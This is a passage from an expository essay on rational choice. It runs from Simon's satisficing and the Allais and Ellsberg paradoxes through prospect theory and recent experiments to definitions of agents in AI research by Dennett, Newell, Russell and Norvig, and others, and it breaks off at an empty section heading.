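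Simon wrote that there was no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations in any complex situation. He admitted that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind. His own evidence was informal, which he called "casual empiricism".

Herbert Simon used chess as one of his examples. He estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. He tried a simpler method on two positions, in which the player looks for a good move rather than the best one. The player searches for a move that leads to a clearly won position, then checks the opponent's replies. This left fewer than 100 lines of play to examine.

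Simon generalised this with the idea of an aspiration level, the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory outcomes. A person looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches this level. Someone who cares about several things can have a separate level for each. For example, a person choosing a job might want at least a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work. They don't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth, so they can choose sensibly even if their preferences are incomplete.

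Simon suggested that people lower their aspirations when satisfactory options are hard to find and raise them when they are easy to find. He thought they may also look for new options. He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to calculate the odds. They were very reluctant to stick to the choices he offered and tried to invent safer ones.

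This flexibility makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. If several options are satisfactory, the person takes the first one they examine, and Simon acknowledged that he had no theory of the order in which people examine them.

### Selling a house

In a house sale, the buyers determine the order of the offers, so the theory makes a definite prediction. Suppose, with all amounts in thousands, that offers arrive one at a time and are equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Each offer costs the seller 2 to obtain, and a refused buyer doesn't come back.

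A seller who accepts anything from some price r upwards should choose r so that one more offer is worth exactly what it costs. The next offer beats r with probability (200 − r)/100, and when it does, it beats it by (200 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying these together and setting the result equal to the cost gives

(200 − r)²/200 = 2

so r = 180. Other rules compare as follows:

| Lowest price accepted | Average number of offers | Average sale price | Average left after costs |
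|---|---|---|---|
| Any (take the first offer) | 1 | 150 | 148 |
| 150 | 2 | 175 | 171 |
| 170 | 3.3 | 185 | 178.3 |
| 180 | 5 | 190 | 180 |
| 190 | 10 | 195 | 175 |
| 199 | 100 | 199.5 | −0.5 |

A rough aspiration of 170 does almost as well as the best rule. The difference is about 1.7, less than the cost of a single offer. Most of the benefit comes from having a sensible standard at all, but an unrealistic one is worse than none, because a seller who holds out for 199 spends the whole sale price on waiting.

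However, we calculated the figure of 180 from the spread of offers, which a real seller doesn't know. If offers ran from 100 to 160, the best rule would be to accept any offer of at least about 144.5, and a seller who held out for 170 would never sell. A seller therefore needs nearly complete information about future offers to work out the best acceptance price, though using a given price takes almost none. Simon made the same point with a slightly different calculation, in which the seller faces a deadline instead of a cost per offer.

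Simon thought that a seller without this information would start high, watch the offers and adjust. If our seller starts at 200 and comes down by 5 after each refusal, they end up with about 174 on average. If they start at 250 instead, they waste ten offers and end up with about 154, which is still better than taking the first offer. They never calculate a probability, and they would eventually sell under the lower spread of offers too.

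This might still count as maximising if we include the time and effort spent searching and thinking, but Simon argued that people generally don't know how much of each they will need, and that finding out takes more of both. He agreed that if they did know, we could work out how persistent they ought to be. His argument seems right about the seller, who can't work out whether learning the spread of offers is worthwhile without already knowing something about it. An observer who knows the spread can still work out how much the seller lost by using a rough rule.

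Simon also suggested that part of what we call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. When people make a decision, they have to take their own computing power as given, just as they do how fast they can run. AI researchers later developed a similar idea into bounded optimality, and psychologists built models of minds that make the best use of limited resources.

Economists were slow to accept the idea. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Milton Friedman and other leading figures had placed research on how people actually decide outside economics. The 1955 paper does not use the term "bounded rationality", now the standard name for his approach. Simon first used it in 1957, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted the paper.

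### An organism that needs very little

In his 1956 sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon asked how little an organism could survive with. He imagined one whose only need is food, which lies in small heaps scattered at random. It can see a short way ahead and store enough energy for a certain number of moves. It wanders until it sees food, goes to it and eats. Simon used the word "satisfice" for behaviour like this, which aims for a good enough result instead of the best one.

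Whether this organism survives depends on simple arithmetic. Suppose that one place in 1,000 has food, that each move brings 100 new places into view, and that the organism can search for 100 moves and still have the energy to reach any food it sees. It will see 10,000 places before it runs out of time. The probability that none of them has food is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about one in 22,000 for each meal. The organism has no map and no probabilities, and it doesn't compare one heap with another. If it also needs water, it can look for whichever it is running short of, without any utility function to say how much water a meal is worth.

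The organism's success depends on its surroundings as much as on its own abilities. If food were ten times scarcer, the same organism would starve before its next meal 37 per cent of the time. If the heaps lay in a few distant clusters instead of being scattered at random, wandering would be a poor way to find them, and an organism that could remember where it had eaten would have a large advantage. Simon concluded that a theory of how organisms choose has to describe their environments, because these determine how much perception and foresight the organisms need.

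## Do people choose this way? Experiments since 1953

Simon had little more than casual observation to set against expected utility. The French economist Maurice Allais found a sharper test, a pair of hypothetical choices that he published in 1953. The prizes are in millions of francs:

- First choice: A is 100 for certain. B is a 10 per cent chance of 500, an 89 per cent chance of 100 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
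- Second choice: C is an 11 per cent chance of 100 and otherwise nothing. D is a 10 per cent chance of 500 and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. Taken singly, both choices look sensible. A removes any risk of ending up with nothing, and D offers a far larger prize at slightly worse odds. But no utility function allows both. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, preferring A to B means

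u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100), and so 0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500)

Preferring D to C means 0.10 × u(500) > 0.11 × u(100), the opposite of what preferring A to B implies, so choosing A and D breaks the independence axiom. Caution doesn't explain these choices, because a cautious person should choose A and C, and a bold one B and D.

Savage himself chose A and D when he first saw a version of the problem in dollars. He then rewrote it as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, which in Allais's francs looks like this:

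| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Savage gets the same prize from A as from B, and the same prize from C as from D. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Savage decided that he preferred the certain prize on those eleven tickets, so he switched from D to C and wrote that he had corrected an error.

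Allais thought that reasonable people may value certainty for its own sake. Choosing both A and D would also be consistent if the outcomes were described in more detail, because drawing ticket 1 may be worse under B, where the person has turned down a certain prize, than under D.

### Betting on unknown odds

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a problem in which, unlike in Allais's, people don't know all the odds. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for correctly guessing the color of a ball drawn at random, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

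Ramsey and Savage had proposed to infer people's probabilities from their bets, but that fails here. Betting on red rather than black implies that P(red) > P(black). Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red). People seem to be avoiding unknown odds. These choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle, because in each comparison a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet they take.

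Ellsberg tried the problem on colleagues rather than running a formal experiment. He reported that several of them still wanted to keep their choices after thinking the problem over in light of the axioms, and that this group included Savage "when last tested by me". Savage apparently stood by his answer to Ellsberg's problem, although he had corrected his answer to Allais's.

People may avoid bets like Ellsberg's for reasons other than the unknown odds. Kovářík, Levin and Wang (2016) offered people simple lotteries, complicated ones with known odds, and one much like Ellsberg's urn. They conclude that a dislike of complexity is an important separate reason.

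### Would people correct themselves?

If people violate the axiom by mistake, they should correct their choices once someone points out the mistake. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested this in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They gave students the Allais and Ellsberg problems with written arguments for both sides, and most of those who had violated the axiom continued to do so. For decades this was the standard evidence that such choices reflect people's real preferences.

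Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reversed the order. Their participants first picked, with money at stake, the general rules they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had picked. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit.

People might accept any rule that sounds official, so the list also included control rules. Sixty per cent of participants picked all six real axioms, while 64.5 per cent picked none of the six controls, according to Nielsen and Rehbeck's appendix tables. These figures suggest that people understood the rules, but they do less to rule out pressure, since someone who has just endorsed a principle may feel obliged to follow it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes this family of methods as involving some sort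 of "education" or "preaching".

The two results are compatible. Independence is attractive as a general rule, and A and D are attractive as particular choices. Whether a person gives up the rule or the choices may depend on which they saw first. If so, the person has no settled preference for the experiment to uncover, which is awkward for both sides.

### Prospect theory

Few people have practice choosing between fortunes, so their choices among Allais's prizes may be a poor guide to ordinary decisions. In *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky (1979) used smaller sums. They gave Israeli students and university staff hypothetical choices in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 a month. In a scaled-down version of Allais's problem, 61 per cent of 72 people made the pair of choices that no utility function fits.

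Four simpler problems show the pattern more clearly. Each is a choice between a larger amount at a lower probability and a smaller amount at a higher one, presented once as a gain and once as a loss. Ninety-five people answered the problems involving 4,000, and 66 answered those involving 6,000.

| Larger amount | Smaller amount | Chose the larger as a gain | Chose the larger as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
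| 4,000 at 80% | 3,000 for certain | 20% | 92% |
| 4,000 at 20% | 3,000 at 25% | 65% | 42% |
| 6,000 at 45% | 3,000 at 90% | 14% | 92% |
| 6,000 at 0.1% | 3,000 at 0.2% | 73% | 30% |

In the top row, which concerns gains, choosing 3,000 for certain implies u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000). In the second row, also about gains, choosing a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 implies 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000). Multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality. The second row has the same options as the first, except that each is mixed with a three-quarters chance of nothing. Under the independence axiom, this difference should not change anyone's choice.

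Since 80 per cent of the group took the certain 3,000 and 65 per cent later took a chance of 4,000, at least 45 per cent must have done both. Kahneman and Tversky report that in every such pair, more than half of the respondents made choices that violated the theory.

These tests work because the two problems share their prizes. If a researcher drew every prize at random from a continuous range, no prize would appear twice, and we could fit any set of answers by choosing a suitable utility for each prize, provided we didn't assume that more money is better. We can therefore learn more about the axioms from a few questions with well-matched prizes than from thousands with random prizes.

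The right-hand column is nearly the reverse of the one beside it. People who refuse to gamble for a gain will gamble to avoid a loss, though the 42 per cent in the second row is too close to half to mean much. Whether people see a gain or a loss can also depend on wording. Kahneman and Tversky told one group that they had been given 1,000 and could have either 500 more for certain or an even chance of 1,000 more. They told another group that they had been given 2,000 and must either lose 500 for certain or take an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups faced the same final sums, 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. In the first group 84 per cent took the certain option, and in the second 69 per cent gambled.

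Bernoulli's theory, in which people care about their final wealth, does not allow for this. The axioms of 1944 do, if losing 500 counts as a different outcome from gaining 500, but another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems is harder to explain that way. It involved a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing and a 25 per cent chance of reaching a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. People had to choose before the game began. The overall odds were the same as in the second row of the table, where 35 per cent chose the 3,000, but 78 per cent of the 141 people who saw the two-stage version chose it. They seem to have ignored the first stage, which both options shared.

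Prospect theory replaces expected utility with two curves. In its simplest form, a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing has the value

V = π(p) × v(x) + π(q) × v(y)

The value function v measures gains and losses from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. It flattens in both directions, so the step from 100 to 200 matters more than the step from 1,100 to 1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. The weighting function π turns probabilities into decision weights. It overweights small probabilities and underweights larger ones, but gives certainty its full weight of 1.

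With the curves that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, 4,000 has 1.288 times the value of 3,000, and the weights for 80, 25 and 20 per cent are about 0.607, 0.291 and 0.261. If the value of 3,000 is 1, then:

- 4,000 at 80 per cent is worth 0.607 × 1.288 = 0.782, less than the 1 from 3,000 for certain.
- 4,000 at 20 per cent is worth 0.261 × 1.288 = 0.336, more than the 0.291 from 3,000 at 25 per cent.

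The two choices no longer conflict, because cutting a probability from 100 per cent to 25 reduces its weight more than cutting it from 80 per cent to 20. The extra weight on small probabilities also explains why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and an insurance policy. Out of 72 people, 72 per cent preferred a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 5,000 to a certain gain of 5, and 83 per cent preferred a certain loss of 5 to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000.

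Bernoulli had argued that people buy insurance because their utility curve flattens as wealth grows, and Kahneman and Tversky devised a policy to test that. It costs half the usual premium. If the house burns down, there is an even chance that the owner pays the other half and the insurer covers everything, and an even chance that the insurer refunds the premium and covers nothing. On Bernoulli's account, anyone undecided about the ordinary policy should want this one. Of 95 Stanford students, 80 per cent turned it down. Apparently people will pay more to remove the last half of a risk than the first half.

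Kahneman and Tversky did not think that people ought to choose in this way. They wrote that the departures from expected utility must lead to unacceptable consequences, which people would normally correct if they noticed them. Some parts of the theory are also less secure than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* cites experiments by Eldad Yechiam and colleagues in which people showed no special aversion to losses, including when the stakes were small or the same choice came up repeatedly.

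### Friedman's defence

Economists had a reply to this evidence before most of it was collected. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions hold, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He and Savage had already used the example of an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of where the balls will go, though nobody supposes that he does the calculations.

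This is an adequate reply to the objection that people don't calculate expected utilities in their heads, but not to Allais's objection, because the theory is meant to predict choices, and A and D are choices. Similarly, if the billiard player regularly missed to the left, that would be evidence against the as-if account of his play.

Friedman's defenders can make the narrower claim that the theory holds for people with practice and real money at stake. The billiard player fits this claim fairly well, because he sees the result of every shot within seconds and because people generally come closer to the ideal in perception and movement than in choices between gambles. But someone choosing a pension does so only once or twice and finds out decades later how it went.

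### Scoring consistency

The experiments so far count violations of particular axioms. A different approach asks how nearly a person's choices fit *any* utility function, whatever its shape. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, did this online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. (The final version appeared in 2014.)

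In each of 25 rounds, a line on a screen showed the ways a person could divide points between two accounts, x and y, and the person chose one. The trade-off was usually uneven, so adding a point to one account meant giving up more or less than one point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and one account at random, and the person received a quarter of a euro for each point they had put in that account in that round.

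Suppose that one line runs from 100 points in x to 50 points in y, and the person picks 20 in x and 40 in y. Another line runs from 50 in x to 100 in y, and they pick 40 in x and 20 in y. On the first line, 40 and 20 would have used up only 80 per cent of the budget:

40/100 + 20/50 = 0.8

They therefore preferred 20 and 40 to a cheaper option. On the second line they chose that other option, although 20 and 40 was cheaper by the same margin. No utility function fits both choices if more points are better. The score is the largest fraction of the original budgets at which all such conflicts disappear, which is 0.8 here. A person whose 25 choices contain no conflict scores 1, and a theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 guarantees that some utility function fits those choices.

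The Dutch participants averaged 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier laboratory version with 50 lines. Someone who clicked at random would still score well above zero, so these scores are not percentages of rationality. A participant could also behave oddly and score a perfect 1, for example by putting every point into x on every line, even when x was the expensive account.

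To catch this, Choi and colleagues added to each person's record a copy of every choice with x and y swapped, because both accounts were equally likely to pay, and scored the two together. The average score fell to 0.733. The person in the example would fail this stricter check on the first line alone, because choosing 40 and 20 instead of 20 and 40 would have given the same chances and left a fifth of the budget unspent.

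Scores on the original test were higher among younger, richer and better-educated people, and among men, by between 2.4 and 5.1 percentage points. Households had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth when the person who managed their money scored one standard deviation higher, compared with others with similar income, education and family structure. The main estimate comes from 517 households, and it hardly changed when Choi and colleagues allowed for earlier income. But this correlation doesn't show that one utility function guides both the test choices and the household's finances, because someone who is careful with an online task may also be careful with a mortgage.

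The test is also easy to pass because it requires complete and transitive preferences but not independence. Someone could make both of Allais's choices and still score 1. Even so, the results suggest that people violate transitivity less than textbooks used to suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many supposed violations compare choices a person made at different times, and the person may have changed their mind in between.

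### Gambles without the risk

The curves of prospect theory might describe how people feel about risk, or the mistakes they make when a calculation is hard. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate the two. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 each and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay what was inside. In the "mirror" version, it would open all the boxes and pay the average, here $22.50. The mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at less than $22.50 is making a mistake.

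People made the same mistakes with mirrors as with lotteries. In the main experiment, with 184 participants recruited online, they undervalued both when 90 boxes paid and overvalued both when only 10 did. Losses reversed the pattern in both. Oprea estimated that the pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and the apparent aversion to losses about 80 per cent as strong. People who made larger errors on mirrors also departed further from the average on lotteries (correlation 0.62). Only 14 per cent of participants showed the pattern in lotteries alone.

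If the result holds, much of what looks like a taste for or against risk is a response to the difficulty of the choice. Shubatt and Yang (2024) had already proposed a similar theory in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, in which apparent probability weighting arises because some options are hard to compare.

The psychologist Uri Simonsohn challenged Oprea's experiment on the research blog Data Colada, using analyses he had done with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Some 21 per cent of participants also showed confusion by giving incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of the same amount. The figure in earlier studies was about 3 per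 cent.

Confused participants can also produce the pattern that Oprea was looking for. Someone who picks at random on a scale from $0 to $25 will give $12.50 on average. That is far too high for a 10 per cent chance of $25, which is worth $2.50, and far too low for a 90 per cent chance, which is worth $22.50. Careless answers can therefore look like the ones prospect theory predicts. Kahneman and Tversky's original questions don't have this weakness, because people had to pick one of two options. Guessing would have pulled the results towards 50 per cent and could not have produced a split of 80 to 20.

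Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the comprehension questions were meant to teach participants, whose errors fell quickly as they worked through them. Oprea also showed that the critics' result depends on using medians. Even among participants who made no errors on those questions, the *mean* value of mirrors departs from the correct one in the direction of prospect theory, and about three-quarters of the individual valuation mistakes go that way. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors also remains. Wu (2025) announced a revised version of the critique in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, a post to a scholarly forum. In the revised version, the critics replied that noisy answers would produce that correlation too.

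Newer experiments mostly favour the critics. When Wu offered people simple choices between two options, they took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones if the gamble was real, but not if it was a mirror. *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. Two patterns, people's caution over small stakes and the reversal in the top two rows of Kahneman and Tversky's table, were robust in risky choices but much weaker in riskless ones once people understood that there was no risk. Bernheim and colleagues also warn that checking whether people understand the question misses a substantial share of the choices that are objectively wrong.

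Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but denies that it threatens prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their value function on how people perceive brightness, loudness and temperature, none of which involves risk, and they never called the results rational. Wakker seems right about the theory as a description, but concedes Oprea's point about advice. If a saver's caution comes partly from misjudging a sum, a financial adviser shouldn't treat all of that caution as something the saver wants.

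### Models learned from millions of choices

The researchers behind all these theories thought of a formula first and then looked for data. Joshua Peterson and colleagues, in *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021), used neural networks to find the formula. They collected online choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles, where earlier datasets had a few hundred at most. They constrained one network to follow expected utility but let its utility curve take any shape. They constrained another to follow prospect theory but let both of that theory's curves vary. In a third, the value of each gamble could depend on the other gamble in the pair.

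Prospect theory with learned curves predicted choices better than expected utility with a learned curve, and a less constrained network, which took both gambles as input together, did better than either. So the value people put on a gamble depends on what they are comparing it with, which both theories rule out. Peterson and colleagues then found a simpler model that predicted almost as well, in which people switch between two value curves and two weighting curves depending on the problem.

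In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues built a model called Centaur by further training an existing language model on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. They then tested it on people whose data had not been used in training. On the usual measure of error, Centaur scored 0.44 on average and the specialised psychological models 0.56. This means that Centaur typically gave the option a person chose a probability of about 64 per cent, against 57 per cent for the older models. It beat them in all but one of the experiments compared, and still predicted well when Binz and colleagues changed the cover story of a task.

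Critics doubt that either project has learned how people decide. Thomas and colleagues, in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024), noticed that Peterson's online participants often chose gambles that were plainly worse than the alternative. When they added random error to a network trained on laboratory data, it predicted the online choices much better, so part of what the original networks had learned was probably inattention. Oprea faced a similar objection. Centaur should share the human mind's limits if it works the same way, but the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven, and could give reaction times of a millisecond.

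If theories are judged only by their predictions, as Friedman proposed, a network with no stated preferences now does better than expected utility, at least on experiments like those it learned from. Such networks still can't replace the agent model for everything economists and advisers use it for. Centaur can estimate how likely a saver is to pick the safer fund, but not whether that choice would be a mistake. A mistake is a failure to get what one wants, and Centaur has no separate representation of what the saver wants.

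Peterson's simpler model stays closer to the definition of an agent. Like expected utility and prospect theory, it multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight, adds up the results for each option, and predicts that people choose the option with the larger total. But the curves that set the values and weights change from one problem to the next, and the more freely they can change, the less it means to say that a person is pursuing a single objective.

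## How AI adopted the agent as its central idea, 1971–1997

While psychologists tested whether people choose as rational agents would, AI researchers applied the same assumption to their machines. These were becoming too complicated to follow step by step, and it was often easier to predict or design one by considering its goals.

### Predicting a system from its goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways of predicting what a chess-playing computer will do, which he called stances:

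- From the physical stance, we work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This would be hopeless for a chess move, but it is how we know that nothing will happen if the machine isn't plugged in.
- From the design stance, we read the program and follow its instructions, assuming that every part works.
- From the intentional stance, we also assume that the design is a good one. We then ask which move is best, given the machine's goals and the information it has.

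Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. A human opponent did better by treating the machine as a clever player and looking for its best move. The choice of stance is practical, so the same person can take the intentional stance while playing the machine and the physical stance while repairing it. Whether the machine "really" has beliefs and desires makes no difference to the prediction, because the calculation would be the same if we called them stored information and goal settings.

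A prediction of this kind can succeed even if we don't know how the system works inside. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He expected the same of any Martians we could talk to. He had to assume only that they could get the answer right and wanted to, so winning the bet would not show how mathematicians multiply.

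Dennett also argued that psychologists who tried to avoid talk of goals were relying on it anyway. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner wanted laws that connect physical stimuli to bodily movements. Suppose a mouse has learned to get food by taking four steps and pressing a bar with its nose, and we move the bar an inch further away. A law about movements implies that the mouse will take four steps and jab at the air. If we assume that the mouse wants the food, we will predict a fifth step.

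Dennett did not think this explains intelligence. If we say the mouse took a fifth step because it wanted food, we take for granted the competence a psychologist has to explain. He called this a loan of intelligence, which the psychologist must eventually repay by finding mechanisms too simple to want anything.

Dennett observes that when a prediction about someone fails, we first suppose that they hadn't heard something or wanted something else, and only later doubt that they are rational. This is sensible with a new acquaintance, but it makes it hard for any behaviour to count against the intentional stance's assumption of rationality. He accepts that real systems are imperfect, and that after enough errors we have to go back to the design stance. Prospect theory partly does this, since its curves describe how people depart from the best choice.

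### Newell's knowledge level

The computer scientist Allen Newell, a longtime collaborator of Herbert Simon, arrived at a similar idea through engineering. *The Knowledge Level* (Newell, 1980), an address published as a journal article in 1982, starts from the fact that engineers describe the same computer at several levels, with voltages at the circuit level, bits at the logic level and symbols at the program level. Each level has its own laws, so a programmer can work without knowing any electronics.

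Newell proposed another level above the program, the knowledge level. At this level, the system is an agent that consists of a body, goals and knowledge. It obeys a single law, the principle of rationality. If the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

This principle does not require the agent to maximise anything. If two actions both lead to the goal, either will do. If actions a and b lead to one goal, and b and c lead to another, the agent takes b and achieves both. But if the goals have no action in common, the principle does not determine which action the agent takes. Newell knew that decision theorists had added preferences and probabilities to deal with such cases, but he doubted that any addition would settle all of them. He thought a utility function over every possible combination of circumstances only appears to settle them,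 because it lists the agent's choices instead of deriving them from goals and knowledge of the task.

He illustrated the gap with *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, a short story by Frank Stockton. A man must open one of two doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman whom he will have to marry. The princess who loves him knows which is which and signals him to open one of them, but the story ends without revealing which one. Newell pointed out that we could not predict her choice even from a complete account of what she knew and wanted.

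Newell defined knowledge as whatever we can attribute to an agent so that its behaviour follows from the principle of rationality. This looks circular, since we can explain any failed prediction by saying we attributed the wrong knowledge. The definition is useful only if an observer can work out the agent's knowledge and goals beforehand. Newell thought this was often possible, because an agent's goals are fairly stable and most of its knowledge is about surroundings the observer can also see.

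On this definition, an agent also knows everything that follows from what it knows. No person does, and Newell accepted that the knowledge level is only an approximation. It is good for predicting that someone can find the bedroom in their own house, or that someone who knows arithmetic can add a column of figures. But it doesn't reliably predict whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will deduce from unfamiliar axioms in a few minutes. To predict those, we have to go down a level and describe how they store and search for information.

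Programmers found the idea natural because they already talked about what programs knew. When they said that a chess program couldn't avoid a draw because it didn't know about repeated positions, they meant that the program as written would not select the right move however much it computed. They could therefore decide what a program needed to know before working out how to store that knowledge.

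Newell recognised that he and Dennett were describing the same class of systems. Dennett treated the description as a strategy that an observer may adopt, but Newell thought that the knowledge level exists as much as circuits do. He argued that levels are more than points of view because not every system has them. For example, we can't describe every electronic circuit in terms of logic.

### Success by someone else's standard

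Newell described a field divided among specialists in areas such as perception, problem solving and representation. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) wrote in *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice* that mainstream AI researchers gave little thought to building whole agents until the mid to late 1980s. By 1995, they could describe AI as the part of computer science that aims to construct agents with aspects of intelligent behaviour. Businesses were interested too, and a British consultancy forecast a market of $3.5 billion by 2000.

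The idea of the agent gave the specialists a common purpose. Russell and Subramanian point out that researchers can then treat planning and reasoning as ways of finding the right thing to do. Researchers who doubted that machines needed to plan or reason could use the same definition.

Russell and Norvig built their textbook around this idea. They describe each type of agent by its percepts, actions, goals and environment. For a program that teaches English, the goal is to maximise the student's score on a test. But they note that the program need not represent its goal, which is only the standard by which we judge the design. A calculator's square-root key, for example, is very accurate without containing any description of what counts as accurate.

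Russell and Norvig therefore choose a goal to evaluate a system, whereas Dennett attributes one to predict what the system will do. A goal that doesn't help with prediction is useless for Dennett's purpose. But for Russell and Norvig, a tutoring program that teaches students nothing still has the goal of raising their scores, although nobody would predict its behaviour from that goal.

This gives an answer to Hans Jonas's complaint that the 1943 definition of purpose left no room for failure. An agent fails when it does badly by the outside measure. The answer works less well for people, who may not accept the measure.

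### Autonomy and the dung beetle

Russell and Norvig say that what is rational for an agent depends partly on its built-in knowledge, so an agent can do well because of what its designer knew. In their example, a clock's manufacturer knows that the owner will fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and sets the clock to adjust itself at the right moment. The clock will show the right time, but the intelligence seems to belong to the manufacturer. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour.

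Their example of too little autonomy is the dung beetle. After laying her eggs, the beetle fetches a ball of dung to plug the nest entrance. If someone takes the ball from her on the way back, she still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution has built in the assumption that the ball is still there, and the beetle never checks it.

Complete autonomy would be no better, since an agent with no built-in knowledge would have to start by acting at random. Animals have reflexes that keep them alive long enough to learn. People learn far more than beetles do, though experience can leave them with rigid assumptions as well. People who step onto a broken escalator often lurch forward, even though they can see it isn't moving.

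Autonomy is hard to judge from an agent's behaviour alone. Russell and Norvig say that an agent that looks up every action in a table has no autonomy, because its designer has worked out all the answers. But the table has an entry for every percept sequence, so the agent acts differently after different experiences, and a large enough table could produce exactly the same behaviour as any learner. Autonomy must then depend partly on where the agent's responses came from, which we cannot tell by watching it.

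### Rival definitions

Russell and Norvig were willing to call a clock an agent because they meant the concept to be a tool for analyzing systems. Others wanted the word to refer only to a particular kind of system. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Carl Hewitt as saying that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" is embarrassing for the rest of AI.

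They distinguish a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. On the weak notion, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- Autonomy: it operates without direct intervention and has some control over its own actions and internal state. This asks for less than Russell and Norvig's autonomy, because the system need not learn.
- Social ability: it can communicate with other agents, and possibly with people.
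- Reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in time.
- Pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals, as well as responding to events.

The clock no longer qualifies as an agent. Under the stronger notion, an agent's designers also describe or build it using concepts we normally apply to people, such as belief, intention and obligation.

But we can describe almost anything in this way. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in which a light switch is a very cooperative agent that passes on current whenever it believes we want it to. We tell it what we want by flicking it. This description fits the switch's behaviour, but it is pointless because we already have a simpler one. Wooldridge and Jennings conclude that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance.

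This excludes the light switch, but it makes agency depend on the observer. A machine could stop being an agent when someone finds a simple explanation of how it works. The light switch is also a problem for Newell, whose evidence that levels are real was that some systems lack them. If every switch can be consistently described as having beliefs and goals, the knowledge level fails that test without a further requirement, such as simplicity.

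Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, looked for a definition that would separate agents from ordinary software. They defined an autonomous agent as part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify, because it runs once a month and the payslips it prints don't normally change what it reads the next time. A thermostat does affect what it senses later, because it heats the air it measures.

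The phrase "its own agenda" is harder to apply. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2018) instead define an agent as a computer system that acts autonomously to meet its "delegated objectives", which come from someone else. They count the thermostat as a trivial agent. If an agenda is an agent's own whenever it is built into the agent, the two definitions hardly differ. If more than that is required, the thermostat does not qualify, and we return to Richard Taylor's complaint that a thermostat's purpose is really that of whoever installed it. Most people at work have both delegated objectives and their own.

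### Committing to a plan

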